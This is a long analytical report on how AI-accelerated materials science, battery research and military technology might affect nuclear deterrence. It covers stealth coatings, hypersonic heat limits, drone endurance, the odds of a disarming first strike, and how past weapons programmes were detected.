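None of the 5,000 GNoME compounds had the same formula as any crystal recorded since 1980. One combined dysprosium, holmium, aluminium, osmium, palladium and platinum, which would be expensive to make even if it proved useful. But theoretical compounds from an older database, produced without generative AI, fell into the known groups about as often as GNoME's did. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to computed materials in general. They also point out that a search for new materials should produce unfamiliar chemistry, although this gives chemists fewer clues about how to make the compounds.

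Some of GNoME's predictions have turned out to be correct. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 17 predicted structures that experimenters had recently made. These matches don't show that GNoME led anyone to the materials. In the forum post *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon*, the writer said they knew of no new material from GNoME and argued that materials science has no store of data comparable to the text of the internet.

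*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab, a robot laboratory in California linked to GNoME, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists doubted that the X-ray data identified the products reliably. An *Author Correction* later confirmed 36 of the compounds, called four inconclusive and dropped one that had been in the training data. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

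That still leaves 36 successes out of 57, or 63 per cent, with little human labour. But at the same pace, one such laboratory would take about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 compounds.

### Made and measured by 2026

AI-led searches have since produced several real superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) reports making two that work below 0.81 and 0.95 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), compared with predictions of 3.37 and 1.88 kelvin. The search at first passed over the second compound because a calculation suggested it might be unstable, so screening can discard good candidates as well as accept bad ones. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield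 thousands more* (2026) presents the result as a substantial step towards large energy savings, but both materials must be kept colder than liquid helium alone can normally keep them.

*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort, in which an AI agent screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and picked out 68,000 likely superconductors. The researchers made four new superconductors, each of which works only below a threshold temperature between 2.5 and 6.5 kelvin. These are real discoveries, but the researchers chose the four carefully, so they are weak evidence about the other candidates.

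General-purpose AI models can also propose materials, but these too are hard to make. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test from the start-up Discovered Materials, had seven models search for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four computed discoveries per run. *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the models produced more than 500 screened candidates, but an assessment of the recipes found only one plausible enough to try in a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Researchers are also trying to rule out impractical designs earlier. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes an MIT addition to generative models that steers them towards stable, practical materials.

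A material that works in the laboratory usually takes another 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). Urgent government demand could shorten that time, as it did for the Haber-Bosch process, and a weapon needs far less of a material than a consumer market does.

### Coatings against radar

Generous and colleagues name stealth, hypersonic missiles and tank armour as uses for new materials. Stealth aircraft have flown since the 1980s. They evade radar mainly through their shape, which deflects radar waves away from the receiver. Coatings absorb some of the remaining waves, often with magnetic particles that turn the waves into heat.

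Radar detection range varies with the fourth root of the power that a target reflects, so even a very good coating reduces the range by much less than it reduces the reflection. A coating that cuts the reflection by 90 per cent reduces the range to 56 per cent of its original value, and one that cuts it by 99 per cent reduces the range to 32 per cent. If a new coating halved the reflection from an already stealthy aircraft, radars would lose only 16 per cent of their range against it.

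Physics also limits how thin an absorbing layer can be. In 2000 the physicist Konstantin Rozanov showed that the minimum thickness grows with the span of wavelengths the layer has to absorb. By his formula, a non-magnetic layer on metal must be at least 8 millimetres thick to absorb 90 per cent of the power from 2 to 18 gigahertz, a range that covers most radars that guide missiles. Extending the range down to 150 megahertz, where some long-range warning radars operate, raises the minimum to nearly 12 centimetres. Magnetic layers can be thinner, but they are heavy. AI may find a passive coating that comes closer to Rozanov's limit, but it can't find one that beats it.

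This is why low-frequency radar is one of the main answers to stealth. In 1999, Serbian forces used an old low-frequency radar to help shoot down an American F-117. Such radars locate an aircraft only roughly, but software could give a better position by combining data from several of them and from infrared cameras. Coatings can also reduce infrared emission. Lowering a surface's emissivity from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the heat it radiates to a third. If air absorbed no infrared, this would reduce the range at which a camera could detect the surface to 58 per cent of its previous value. However, the surface would also reflect more heat from its surroundings and cool less well, and no coating hides the engine exhaust.

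AI could help a good deal with designing stealth coatings, because computers can accurately calculate how a layered surface reflects radar. Durability is harder to calculate. The B-2 bomber's coatings needed so much care that the US Air Force kept the aircraft in climate-controlled hangars. No government has announced an AI-designed coating that has survived years of service.

A stealthier bomber could attack a command post with less warning, but it would be poorly suited to a disarming strike. At 900 km/h it would take about 100 minutes to reach a target 1,500 kilometres inland, and the United States has only 65 nuclear bombers. The same research may help defenders of mobile launchers more, because camouflage netting doesn't have to fly and can therefore be much thicker than an aircraft's skin and absorb a wider range of wavelengths.

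### Heat at hypersonic speed

A hypersonic vehicle flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic missile warheads already do this, but their re-entry is brief enough that their heat shields can burn away gradually. A hypersonic glider spends many minutes in the upper atmosphere and has to keep its shape, because the shape produces the lift that lets it manoeuvre.

The heating of a glider's nose rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The hot surface sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so when the two balance, temperature rises as speed to the power of three-quarters. A nose that survived 2,400 kelvin instead of 2,000 would therefore allow about 27 per cent more speed at the same height. The designer could instead keep the same speed and make the nose about four times as sharp, which reduces drag.

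Russia and China have hypersonic gliders in service, so existing materials are good enough for at least one flight. Carbon composites keep their strength at very high temperatures, but oxygen attacks them unless a coating protects them. Some ceramics resist heat better but crack more easily. Calculations have helped find new ceramics. In 2015 researchers at Brown University predicted that a compound of hafnium, carbon and nitrogen would melt at a higher temperature than any known material, and in 2020 a Russian group made one that outlasted hafnium carbide when heated. A nose cone also has to resist oxidation and sudden heating, and a factory must be able to shape it without hidden flaws.

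A better glider would add little to a nuclear attack on silos, which accurate ballistic warheads can already destroy. It could do more against mobile launchers. A missile that averages 2 kilometres a second takes just over eight minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres. In that time, a launcher moving at 50 km/h could reach any point in an area of about 150 square kilometres. At 2.5 kilometres a second, the area falls to about 97 square kilometres. The smaller area would help the attacker, but a conventional warhead would still need to find the launcher again at the end of its flight.

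Heat-resistant materials would also benefit interceptors that operate inside the atmosphere. Many of these steer with an infrared sensor behind a window, which must stay clear and not glow as it heats up. Interceptors in orbit would gain much less because they work mostly above the air. A heat-resistant skin would also protect a missile from lasers.

### Would a warmer superconductor expose submarines?

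A superconducting loop can measure extremely small changes in a magnetic field, which makes it useful for detecting metal hulls. Pruet and colleagues suggest that superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make such sensors easier to deploy in large numbers. As of February 2026, they knew of no confirmed AI breakthrough in this area.

The biggest improvement of that kind came in 1987. Early superconductors needed liquid helium, at 4.2 kelvin, but that year physicists found one that works below 93 kelvin, so liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, could cool it. To move one watt of heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin, a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 watts of power at 4.2 kelvin but only 2.9 at 77, and real refrigerators need several times more. Geologists have used nitrogen-cooled sensors to look for ore since the early 2000s, yet no navy is publicly known to have built a submarine-tracking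 network from them.

The newest superconductivity record would save much less power. In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) raised the highest temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure from 133 kelvin, the record since 1993, to 151. They squeezed crystals of a copper oxide to more than 100,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled them to 4.2 kelvin and released the pressure suddenly, which preserved part of the temperature gain. If a sensor runs at two-thirds of the maximum temperature at which its material superconducts, the new record would cut the theoretical minimum cooling power from 2.4 watts to 2.0 for each watt of heat removed.

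The crystals were also only about a tenth of a millimetre across, and warming one to room temperature lowered its limit from 147 kelvin to 143. *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* (2026) reports evidence of superconductivity at a still higher temperature in a related material, but only under pressure. Neither result came from an AI search. The best of the superconductors from the AI-led work described earlier works at 6.5 kelvin, so it would again need cooling to liquid-helium temperatures.

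AI searches for new superconductors may miss the largest advance. Li and colleagues built a model that predicts the temperature at which a material superconducts, and trained it on calculations of how electrons interact with vibrations in a crystal. These interactions explain ordinary superconductors but not the copper oxides, whose discovery was a surprise. In the crystal database that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the group containing many of the copper oxides has 378 members, none from before 1986. A model trained on the materials known in 1985 would have had little basis for predicting them. However, Albu Mustaf and colleagues note that theorists correctly predicted a family of hydrogen compounds that superconduct at much higher temperatures, though only under enormous pressure.

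The main problem in magnetic detection is natural magnetic noise at sea, which already limits the range of very sensitive sensors. A superconductor that needed no cooling would not solve this problem, but it would make each sensor smaller and cheaper to run, which matters most for a large network of drones or seabed stations. Sensors built with it would also have to compete with quantum magnetometers that already work without superconductors or deep cooling.

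### What a kilogram of battery can hold

Engineers compare batteries by the watt-hours (Wh) of energy they store per kilogram. Mass-produced lithium-ion cells hold roughly 180 Wh if they use iron phosphate, which is cheap and durable, and 250 to 300 if they use nickel. The American company Amprius sells cells that use silicon instead of graphite and hold up to 450. Complete battery packs store less per kilogram than their cells because casing, wiring and cooling add weight.

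Laboratory cells store more energy per kilogram. In 2025, researchers at Tianjin University reported a lithium-metal cell that stored 604 Wh per kilogram and lasted about 100 charges. In January 2026, the Finnish company Donut Lab announced a solid-state vehicle battery that it said would store 400 Wh per kilogram and last 100,000 charges, a claim many battery specialists doubted.

Solid-state batteries replace the usual flammable liquid between the electrodes with a solid that conducts lithium, and AI has begun to help search for such solids. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a successor to the A-Lab that can handle materials that air would spoil. AI agents planned the work, and the lab made and tested 352 samples in one family of lithium conductors. This approach speeds up ordinary battery research and produces measurements as well as predictions. However,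 a material that conducts well must still work between two electrodes for hundreds of charges.

### An underwater drone on patrol

The power that a drone needs to push through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If its battery stores energy *E* and its electronics draw a constant power *H*, its endurance at speed *v* is

*t* = *E* / (*kv*³ + *H*)

where *k* depends on the drone's size, shape and propeller. Take a drone 1 metre wide and about 10 metres long. A reasonable value of *k* is 100, with speed in metres per second and power in watts. Suppose that it carries 2 tonnes of cells and that its sensors and computers use 200 watts.

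| Speed | Power needed | Endurance at 250 Wh per kilogram | Endurance at 500 Wh per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 knots | 0.57 kW | 37 days | 73 days |
| 5 knots | 1.9 kW | 11 days | 22 days |
| 10 knots | 13.8 kW | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| 20 knots | 109 kW | 4.6 hours | 9.2 hours |

Doubling the stored energy doubles the drone's endurance at any given speed. But if the drone must stay out for the same time, the cube law means that doubling the energy raises its speed by only about 26 per cent, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Going twice as fast for the same time would take eight times the energy. The next table applies this to the batteries described above.

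| Battery | Wh per kilogram | Endurance at 5 knots | Speed it could hold for 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron phosphate, mass-produced | 180 | 8 days | 4.4 knots |
| Nickel-based, mass-produced | 250 | 11 days | 5.0 knots |
| Silicon, sold in small quantities | 450 | 20 days | 6.2 knots |
| Lithium metal, laboratory | 604 | 26 days | 6.9 knots |

Trailing a missile submarine would take both speed and endurance. To follow one at 5 knots through a 70-day patrol, this drone would need batteries that store about 1,600 Wh per kilogram, more than two and a half times what the Tianjin cell stores. If the submarine sped up to 20 knots, keeping pace for an hour would use more than a fifth of the charge in an ordinary lithium-ion battery, while the submarine's reactor could sustain that speed for weeks. But higher speed makes the submarine noisier, so a captain who had to sprint away from every suspected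 drone would lose much of the benefit of a quiet boat.

Drones could follow a submarine in relays. At 5 knots, following it for 70 days would take seven drones with ordinary cells or four with the silicon ones, not counting the journeys to and from the submarine. Better batteries would therefore make a relay cheaper, but each new drone would still have to be in the right place to take over.

A navy can get more endurance from existing batteries by building larger underwater drones. A drone twice as long, wide and tall has eight times the volume for batteries but only about four times the drag, so it lasts about twice as long at the same speed. It is also more expensive and easier to detect. Very slow drones already last for months. In 2009 an underwater glider, which moves by changing its buoyancy, crossed the Atlantic in 221 days at an average of less than one knot. Similar gliders could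 listen for submarines along a route they use, but would be too slow to follow them.

At low speed, the electronics matter as much as the battery. An onboard AI processor that added 300 watts to the power draw would cut the drone's endurance from 37 days to 24 at 3 knots, but would hardly change it at 10 knots. The battery's volume also matters, because if a lighter battery takes up just as much room, the designer may have to add ballast to stop the drone from floating up.

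### Aircraft and lasers

An electric aircraft's range is proportional to the energy its battery stores per kilogram. A small aircraft with a glide ratio of 20 and an efficiency of 75 per cent, carrying 40 per cent of its weight in batteries that store 250 watt-hours per kilogram, could fly about 550 kilometres, or five and a half hours at 100 km/h. Doubling the energy per kilogram would give it 11 hours. Fuel-burning drones such as the American MQ-9 can already stay up for more than a day, so even with that improvement the electric aircraft would not match them for long searches.

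Solar aircraft are the exception, since their batteries only have to last the night. In 2025 the Zephyr, a very light solar aircraft, stayed up for 67 days. Better cells would let such aircraft carry heavier sensors or fly through longer winter nights. At 20 kilometres up, the horizon is about 500 kilometres away, so an aircraft outside a country's borders could watch launchers near the edge of its territory. But many Russian and Chinese launchers are much further inland, and a slow aircraft flying over either country to watch them would be an easy target.

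Laser weapons would gain more from batteries that release energy faster, and from materials that carry heat away, than from batteries that store more energy. A 3-megawatt laser, the kind the American Physical Society considered for use against missiles, would draw 9 megawatts if it turned a third of its electricity into light. A 20-second shot would use 50 kilowatt-hours, which 200 kilograms of ordinary cells could store. But if each kilogram of cells could supply 2 kilowatts, the laser would need 4.5 tonnes of them to deliver that energy fast enough. The shot would also leave 120 megajoules of waste heat, enough to melt about 360 kilograms of ice.

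### Fires, factories and China

Cells that store more energy can also release more of it in a fire. In 2008 a fire broke out on an American mini-submarine while its lithium-ion batteries were charging, and the US Navy never returned it to service. In lithium-metal cells, the metal can also grow needles that connect the electrodes and cause a short circuit. A battery fire on a drone endangers fewer people, unless the drone is inside a crewed submarine.

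Batteries that wear out after relatively few charges are less of a problem for drones than for cars. A cell that lasts for 100 charges would wear out in months in a car used daily. In a drone that made three-week patrols, the same cell could last nearly six years at sea, unless it deteriorated with age first. Armed forces could therefore adopt some of these batteries before car makers do, and pay more for them.

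China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and processes over 90 per cent of the graphite that goes into them. It used that position in 2024, when its sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio forced the company to ration customers to one battery per drone. In October 2025 China announced that exporters would need licences for cells storing 300 Wh per kilogram or more, but in November it suspended the rule for a year. Starting in October 2027, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying batteries from six Chinese companies.

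A laboratory that finds a better cell may thus depend on a rival's factories to make it. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to reduce a similar dependence on rare earth elements, whose supply China also dominates, by using AI to improve production and find substitutes. Silicon and lithium-metal electrodes could likewise reduce dependence on China for graphite. But Chinese companies have the most experience in turning new designs into reliable cells at scale, so they may be the first to mass-produce a battery that someone else invents.

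## Could a lead in AI-driven science disarm a nuclear rival?

An advance in submarine detection, missile defence or codebreaking alone would threaten only part of a large nuclear arsenal. Some writers argue that a state far enough ahead in AI could advance in all these fields at once and defeat the whole arsenal. Critics reply that, before its rival responded, the state would have to become almost certain that an attack it could never rehearse would succeed.

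### The argument

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI could provide one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) attributes a similar claim to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. According to the paper, the three argued in 2025 that the prospect of one state dominating the others would be an unacceptable threat to them.

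Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has worked out the military side in more detail, first on his blog, pimpale, and then in a June 2026 article for the newsletter AI Frontiers. He doesn't assume superintelligence, only AI that can do most programming and routine office work by the mid-2030s. The advocates' case comes down to five premises:

1. AI greatly speeds up military research and makes its products cheaper.
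2. One state keeps a lead in AI for long enough to exploit it.
3. That state builds and fields the new systems before its rival adapts.
4. Together, the systems defeat every part of the rival's force.
5. The state's leaders trust the systems enough to attack, or to threaten an attack.

The conclusion depends on all five. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all five being true would be about 17 per cent.

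### Would weapons become ten times cheaper?

Pimpale's argument depends more on lower costs than on new discoveries. He thinks satellites, interceptors and missiles could become ten times cheaper without any progress in robotics, because aerospace companies spend so much on mental work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

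Those figures support a smaller saving than tenfold. If AI made all research and administration free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of their present budgets on production and launches, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, those remaining costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that production budgets include engineers' salaries and parts like the star tracker, whose price mostly reflects design and testing. That allows some further saving, but its size depends on the share spent on technicians, materials and fuel, which he doesn't give.

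### A seven-month lead

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm a rival. He put the American lead over China at about seven months. The United States would therefore need a lead three to nine times as long, unless something else kept China from catching up.

He gives two reasons why it might grow. The leading state's AI would help build its successors, and governments would probably stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories, as researchers do now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes the opposing argument that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

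The effect of a lead depends on the gap in capability as well as the gap in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems, but not over one whose AI was only slightly behind. A seven-month lead would mean a small gap in capability if AI improved gradually and a large one if it improved in sudden jumps. Pruet and colleagues leave open which is more likely, and whether ten times as much computing power would produce discoveries decisively faster. They observe that AI models tend to improve at many tasks together, which makes it more plausible that the leader would advance in several military fields at once.

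### From invention to a working force

Armed forces often take years to make good use of an invention. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, and probably fought less effectively as a result. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". A country with ample access to the technology would not benefit if it could not absorb it.

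In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon explains part of the delay. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories to produce it, and the armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the weapon. People disagree about those decisions and withhold information. AI could write the plans and documentation, as Pimpale expects, but it would not settle a dispute between an air force and a navy over which should pay.

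The rival also has to adapt, and it may be just as slow. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast the threatened state responds. The defender often has the easier task because it can use decoys or netting without matching the attacker's AI. Pimpale replies that the attacker's better AI would find an answer to each countermeasure more quickly. But if the answer is a new satellite, the attacker still has to build and launch it, while the defender only has to buy more netting.

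Software is the exception, because a state that used AI to get more from data it already collected would need little new equipment. Winter-Levy thinks its rivals might not notice. A dangerous gap could therefore open much faster in intelligence analysis than in missile defence.

### Defeating every part at once

Pimpale lists six requirements for a disarming strike. The attacker must prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos and intercept whatever survives. It must also overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible, and that each has remained an obstacle only because meeting it on the necessary scale was too expensive.

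Fearon doubts that money is the only obstacle. A worried state could keep bombers in the air or hide weapons in remote orbits. He also relays a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where foreign navies could not reach them. Command systems also have backups and protection. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Even with their communications cut, British submarine captains would still have a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

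Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, nobody could rule out any threat or plan against one. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly points out that nobody can say exactly what an AI-designed "wonder weapon" would look like. The objection works well against Aschenbrenner's general claim but has less force against Pimpale, whose argument relies on radar satellites, underwater drones and orbiting interceptors, all of which engineers can already assess.

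Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable, meaning no computer could do it in a useful time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Intractability results usually concern the hardest cases, and approximate methods often do well on ordinary ones. But a defender using decoys would be trying to create the hardest cases.

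### Ninety-nine per cent of 1,500 warheads

Suppose a rival has 1,500 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 99 per cent of them. Fifteen survive, enough to hit 15 cities. If the attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying all 1,500 would be about one in 3.5 million. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.993 per cent chance of destroying each one.

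Missile defence greatly improves these odds. The table is based on the same 99 per cent attack, followed by a defence that stops 90 per cent of the surviving warheads.

| Warheads before the attack | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 | 1 in 3.5 million | 22% |
| 600 | 6 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 55% | 94% |

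Because many warheads share a submarine or a missile, the chance that none survive and the chance that many survive would both be higher than these figures imply.

The attacker must also succeed at several separate tasks. Suppose it must destroy the submarines, destroy the land-based forces and prevent a launch on warning, with an independent 95 per cent chance of success at each. Its chance of succeeding at all three is 0.95³, or 86 per cent, which leaves a one-in-seven chance of failure. For a 99 per cent chance of overall success, it would need about 99.7 per cent at each task.

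Missile defence can make up for failures elsewhere, so it doesn't multiply the difficulty in this way. If the first strike had an 86 per cent chance of complete success, and the defence had an 80 per cent chance of stopping everything that survived a failed one, the overall chance would rise to 97 per cent. This is why Pimpale says that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable. The weakness of present defences, and the ways around them, therefore seriously undermine his case.

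How certain the leaders must be of success before attacking depends on what they stand to gain and lose. If *G* is the value of success and *L* is the loss from failure, attacking is better on average than doing nothing only when the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). That threshold is 99 per cent if failure is 99 times as bad as success is good, but only 80 per cent if failure is four times as bad.

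Nuclear strategists disagree about the size of that loss. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long believed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that forces that can limit the damage are worth having. A government already at war, or one that cared less about its citizens, might also accept worse odds.

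### Trusting an attack that nobody has tried

The leaders would also need to know their odds of success. Testers need about 300 successful trials in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an operation works at least 99 times in 100, and they cannot run even one trial of a disarming strike.

The attacker could test some of the parts without alerting its rival. It could fly missiles over its own ranges, hunt its own submarines, and follow the rival's submarines in peacetime, as navies already do. That would give real evidence about the hardest part. Malware is much harder to test, according to Winter-Levy, because trying it on the rival's command network might look like the start of an attack, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it. No trial would show how all the parts worked together against a rival on full alert. Fearon cannot see how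 even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds for thousands of uncertain steps that nobody had tried together in combat.

Doubt about the estimate lowers the odds further. Suppose an AI system calculates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has missed something important, which would reduce the chance of success to 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then about 94 per cent. Lalwani asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

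A president might too readily believe that a disarming strike would work. Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it disappoints them, until experience brings their expectations into line. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft partly because they trusted a system that had misidentified the planes. Armed forces test their equipment strictly to avoid such mistakes. But no government will ever gain experience of disarming strikes, so an overconfident government would have little to correct its expectations.

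### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want another war or the blame for starting one. He takes this as evidence that states do not always use the power they have.

The United States had limited striking power during its nuclear monopoly. Its stockpile held 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its army's ability to advance into western Europe. American restraint is therefore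 weak evidence of how a state would behave if it could disarm a rival at little risk.

Later periods come closer to testing whether a country would attack a rival it could disarm. According to Pimpale, the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and a secret study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack in either period. But these cases all involve one democracy, and by 1983 the Soviet Union also had missiles at sea.

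We can learn more about threats from the years of the US nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, but it tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. American bombs did not prevent the blockade, and the United States supplied the city by air.

### Threatening instead of attacking

A state that could disarm its rival might prefer to reveal that ability. Pimpale describes a leading state that builds its forces openly until the rival sees that resistance is hopeless and gives in without a fight. This would avoid deaths and leave little for spies to expose, but it would also show the rival what it had to counter.

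A threat can work at lower odds than an attack needs. The threatened government has to compare how bad conceding would be with how bad an attack would be, multiplied by the chance that one will come. If an attack would be 100 times as bad as conceding, a 1 per cent chance of one is reason enough to concede. But if the demand is to surrender territory or give up power, conceding may be nearly as bad as an attack, so the threat works only if an attack is almost certain to follow a refusal.

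The same reasoning applies to the state making the threat, because it risks its own cities if the rival keeps even a few weapons. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea is the best evidence for this. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its wealth, yet cannot make it give way on the matters it cares about most. The United States cannot rule out that some North Korean missiles would survive an attack, even though North Korea cannot count on it.

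A leading state could instead make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this strategy but notes that nobody can reliably predict which demand would trigger such a war. That may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour.

### Does a smaller arsenal change the answer?

The attack and defence in the table would have a 94 per cent chance of stopping every warhead in an arsenal of 60, compared with 22 per cent for an arsenal of 1,500. The remaining 6 per cent is still a serious risk of losing a city. The attacker would also usually gain less by disarming a small power than a large one.

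*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks nuclear powers by how hard they would be to disarm, based on their ability to adapt as well as the size of their arsenals. It ranks China as the hardest because China has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons gave it to improve them. Russia, which has far more warheads but little AI, comes second, and the smaller nuclear powers are the easiest. The ranking probably exaggerates how much AI a defender needs, since many countermeasures are simple, and Russia might get advanced AI from China.

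Small nuclear powers also have allies. Pimpale notes that a country attacking one NATO member might have to disarm several states at once, so its allies' warheads help protect Britain, along with its own 225. North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia, and it can bombard Seoul without nuclear weapons.

### Winning conventional wars

A commentary from LawAI, which studies law and AI, considers the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. It argues that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone will be in danger, whoever wins, if AGI breaks deterrence. But a state could also gain a large advantage in conventional war while its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Gaining that advantage requires much less than a disarming strike would.

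Fearon expects AI to help militaries target conventional weapons more accurately and break into enemy networks. The first state to exploit AI this way might seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to expose themselves to advance. If neither side could be sure that its networks were free of hostile software, both might also hesitate to begin a complicated operation.

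Superior technology doesn't guarantee even conventional success, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. An attacker facing a nuclear power would also have to avoid provoking nuclear use without knowing what would provoke it, and might do so by accident. Horowitz warns that some states run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could disable part of a nuclear deterrent.

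## Would a state see a breakthrough, or an attack, coming?

A state can adapt to a rival's discovery only if it learns of it in time. Past weapons programmes gave outsiders years of clues because they needed many people, large sites and unusual materials. Research inside a data centre would give far fewer clues until someone tried to build the result. An attack already under way is easier to detect, but a government may have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

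### How outsiders followed the Soviet bomb

Even the secret Soviet atomic programme left traces. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalls that his intelligence section had been waiting for such a lead. Analysts later judged that the calcium was almost certainly for turning uranium or thorium compounds into metal, not for slowing nuclear reactions as the engineer had thought.

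People left a trail too. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt describes following the German scientists who went to work on the Soviet programme. The sites were harder to find because, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviet Union built its closed nuclear cities deep in forests and left them off maps. Lowenhaupt writes in *Mission to Birch Woods* that American U-2 spy planes first photographed them in August 1957, which was eight years after the first Soviet bomb test.

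The first of those tests gave the clearest sign, but only after the bomb worked. It set off the American detection system's 112th alert, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Ankit Panda writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that even then, President Truman seems to have still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

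Some programmes escape notice for years. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear work until 1991, as Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Inspectors have concentrated on the uranium or plutonium for a bomb because making it takes large plants or releases detectable traces, while the final work on the weapon can be done in a small laboratory.

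States also fear programmes that do not exist or are less advanced than they think. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. German scientists still had no working reactor when the war ended, while the Americans had had one since December 1942.

### Research inside a data centre

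Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries in a data centre with "minimal observability". Science has always needed many human researchers, whose activity gave rivals some signs of what was going on. If AI does most of the work, some of those signs may disappear.

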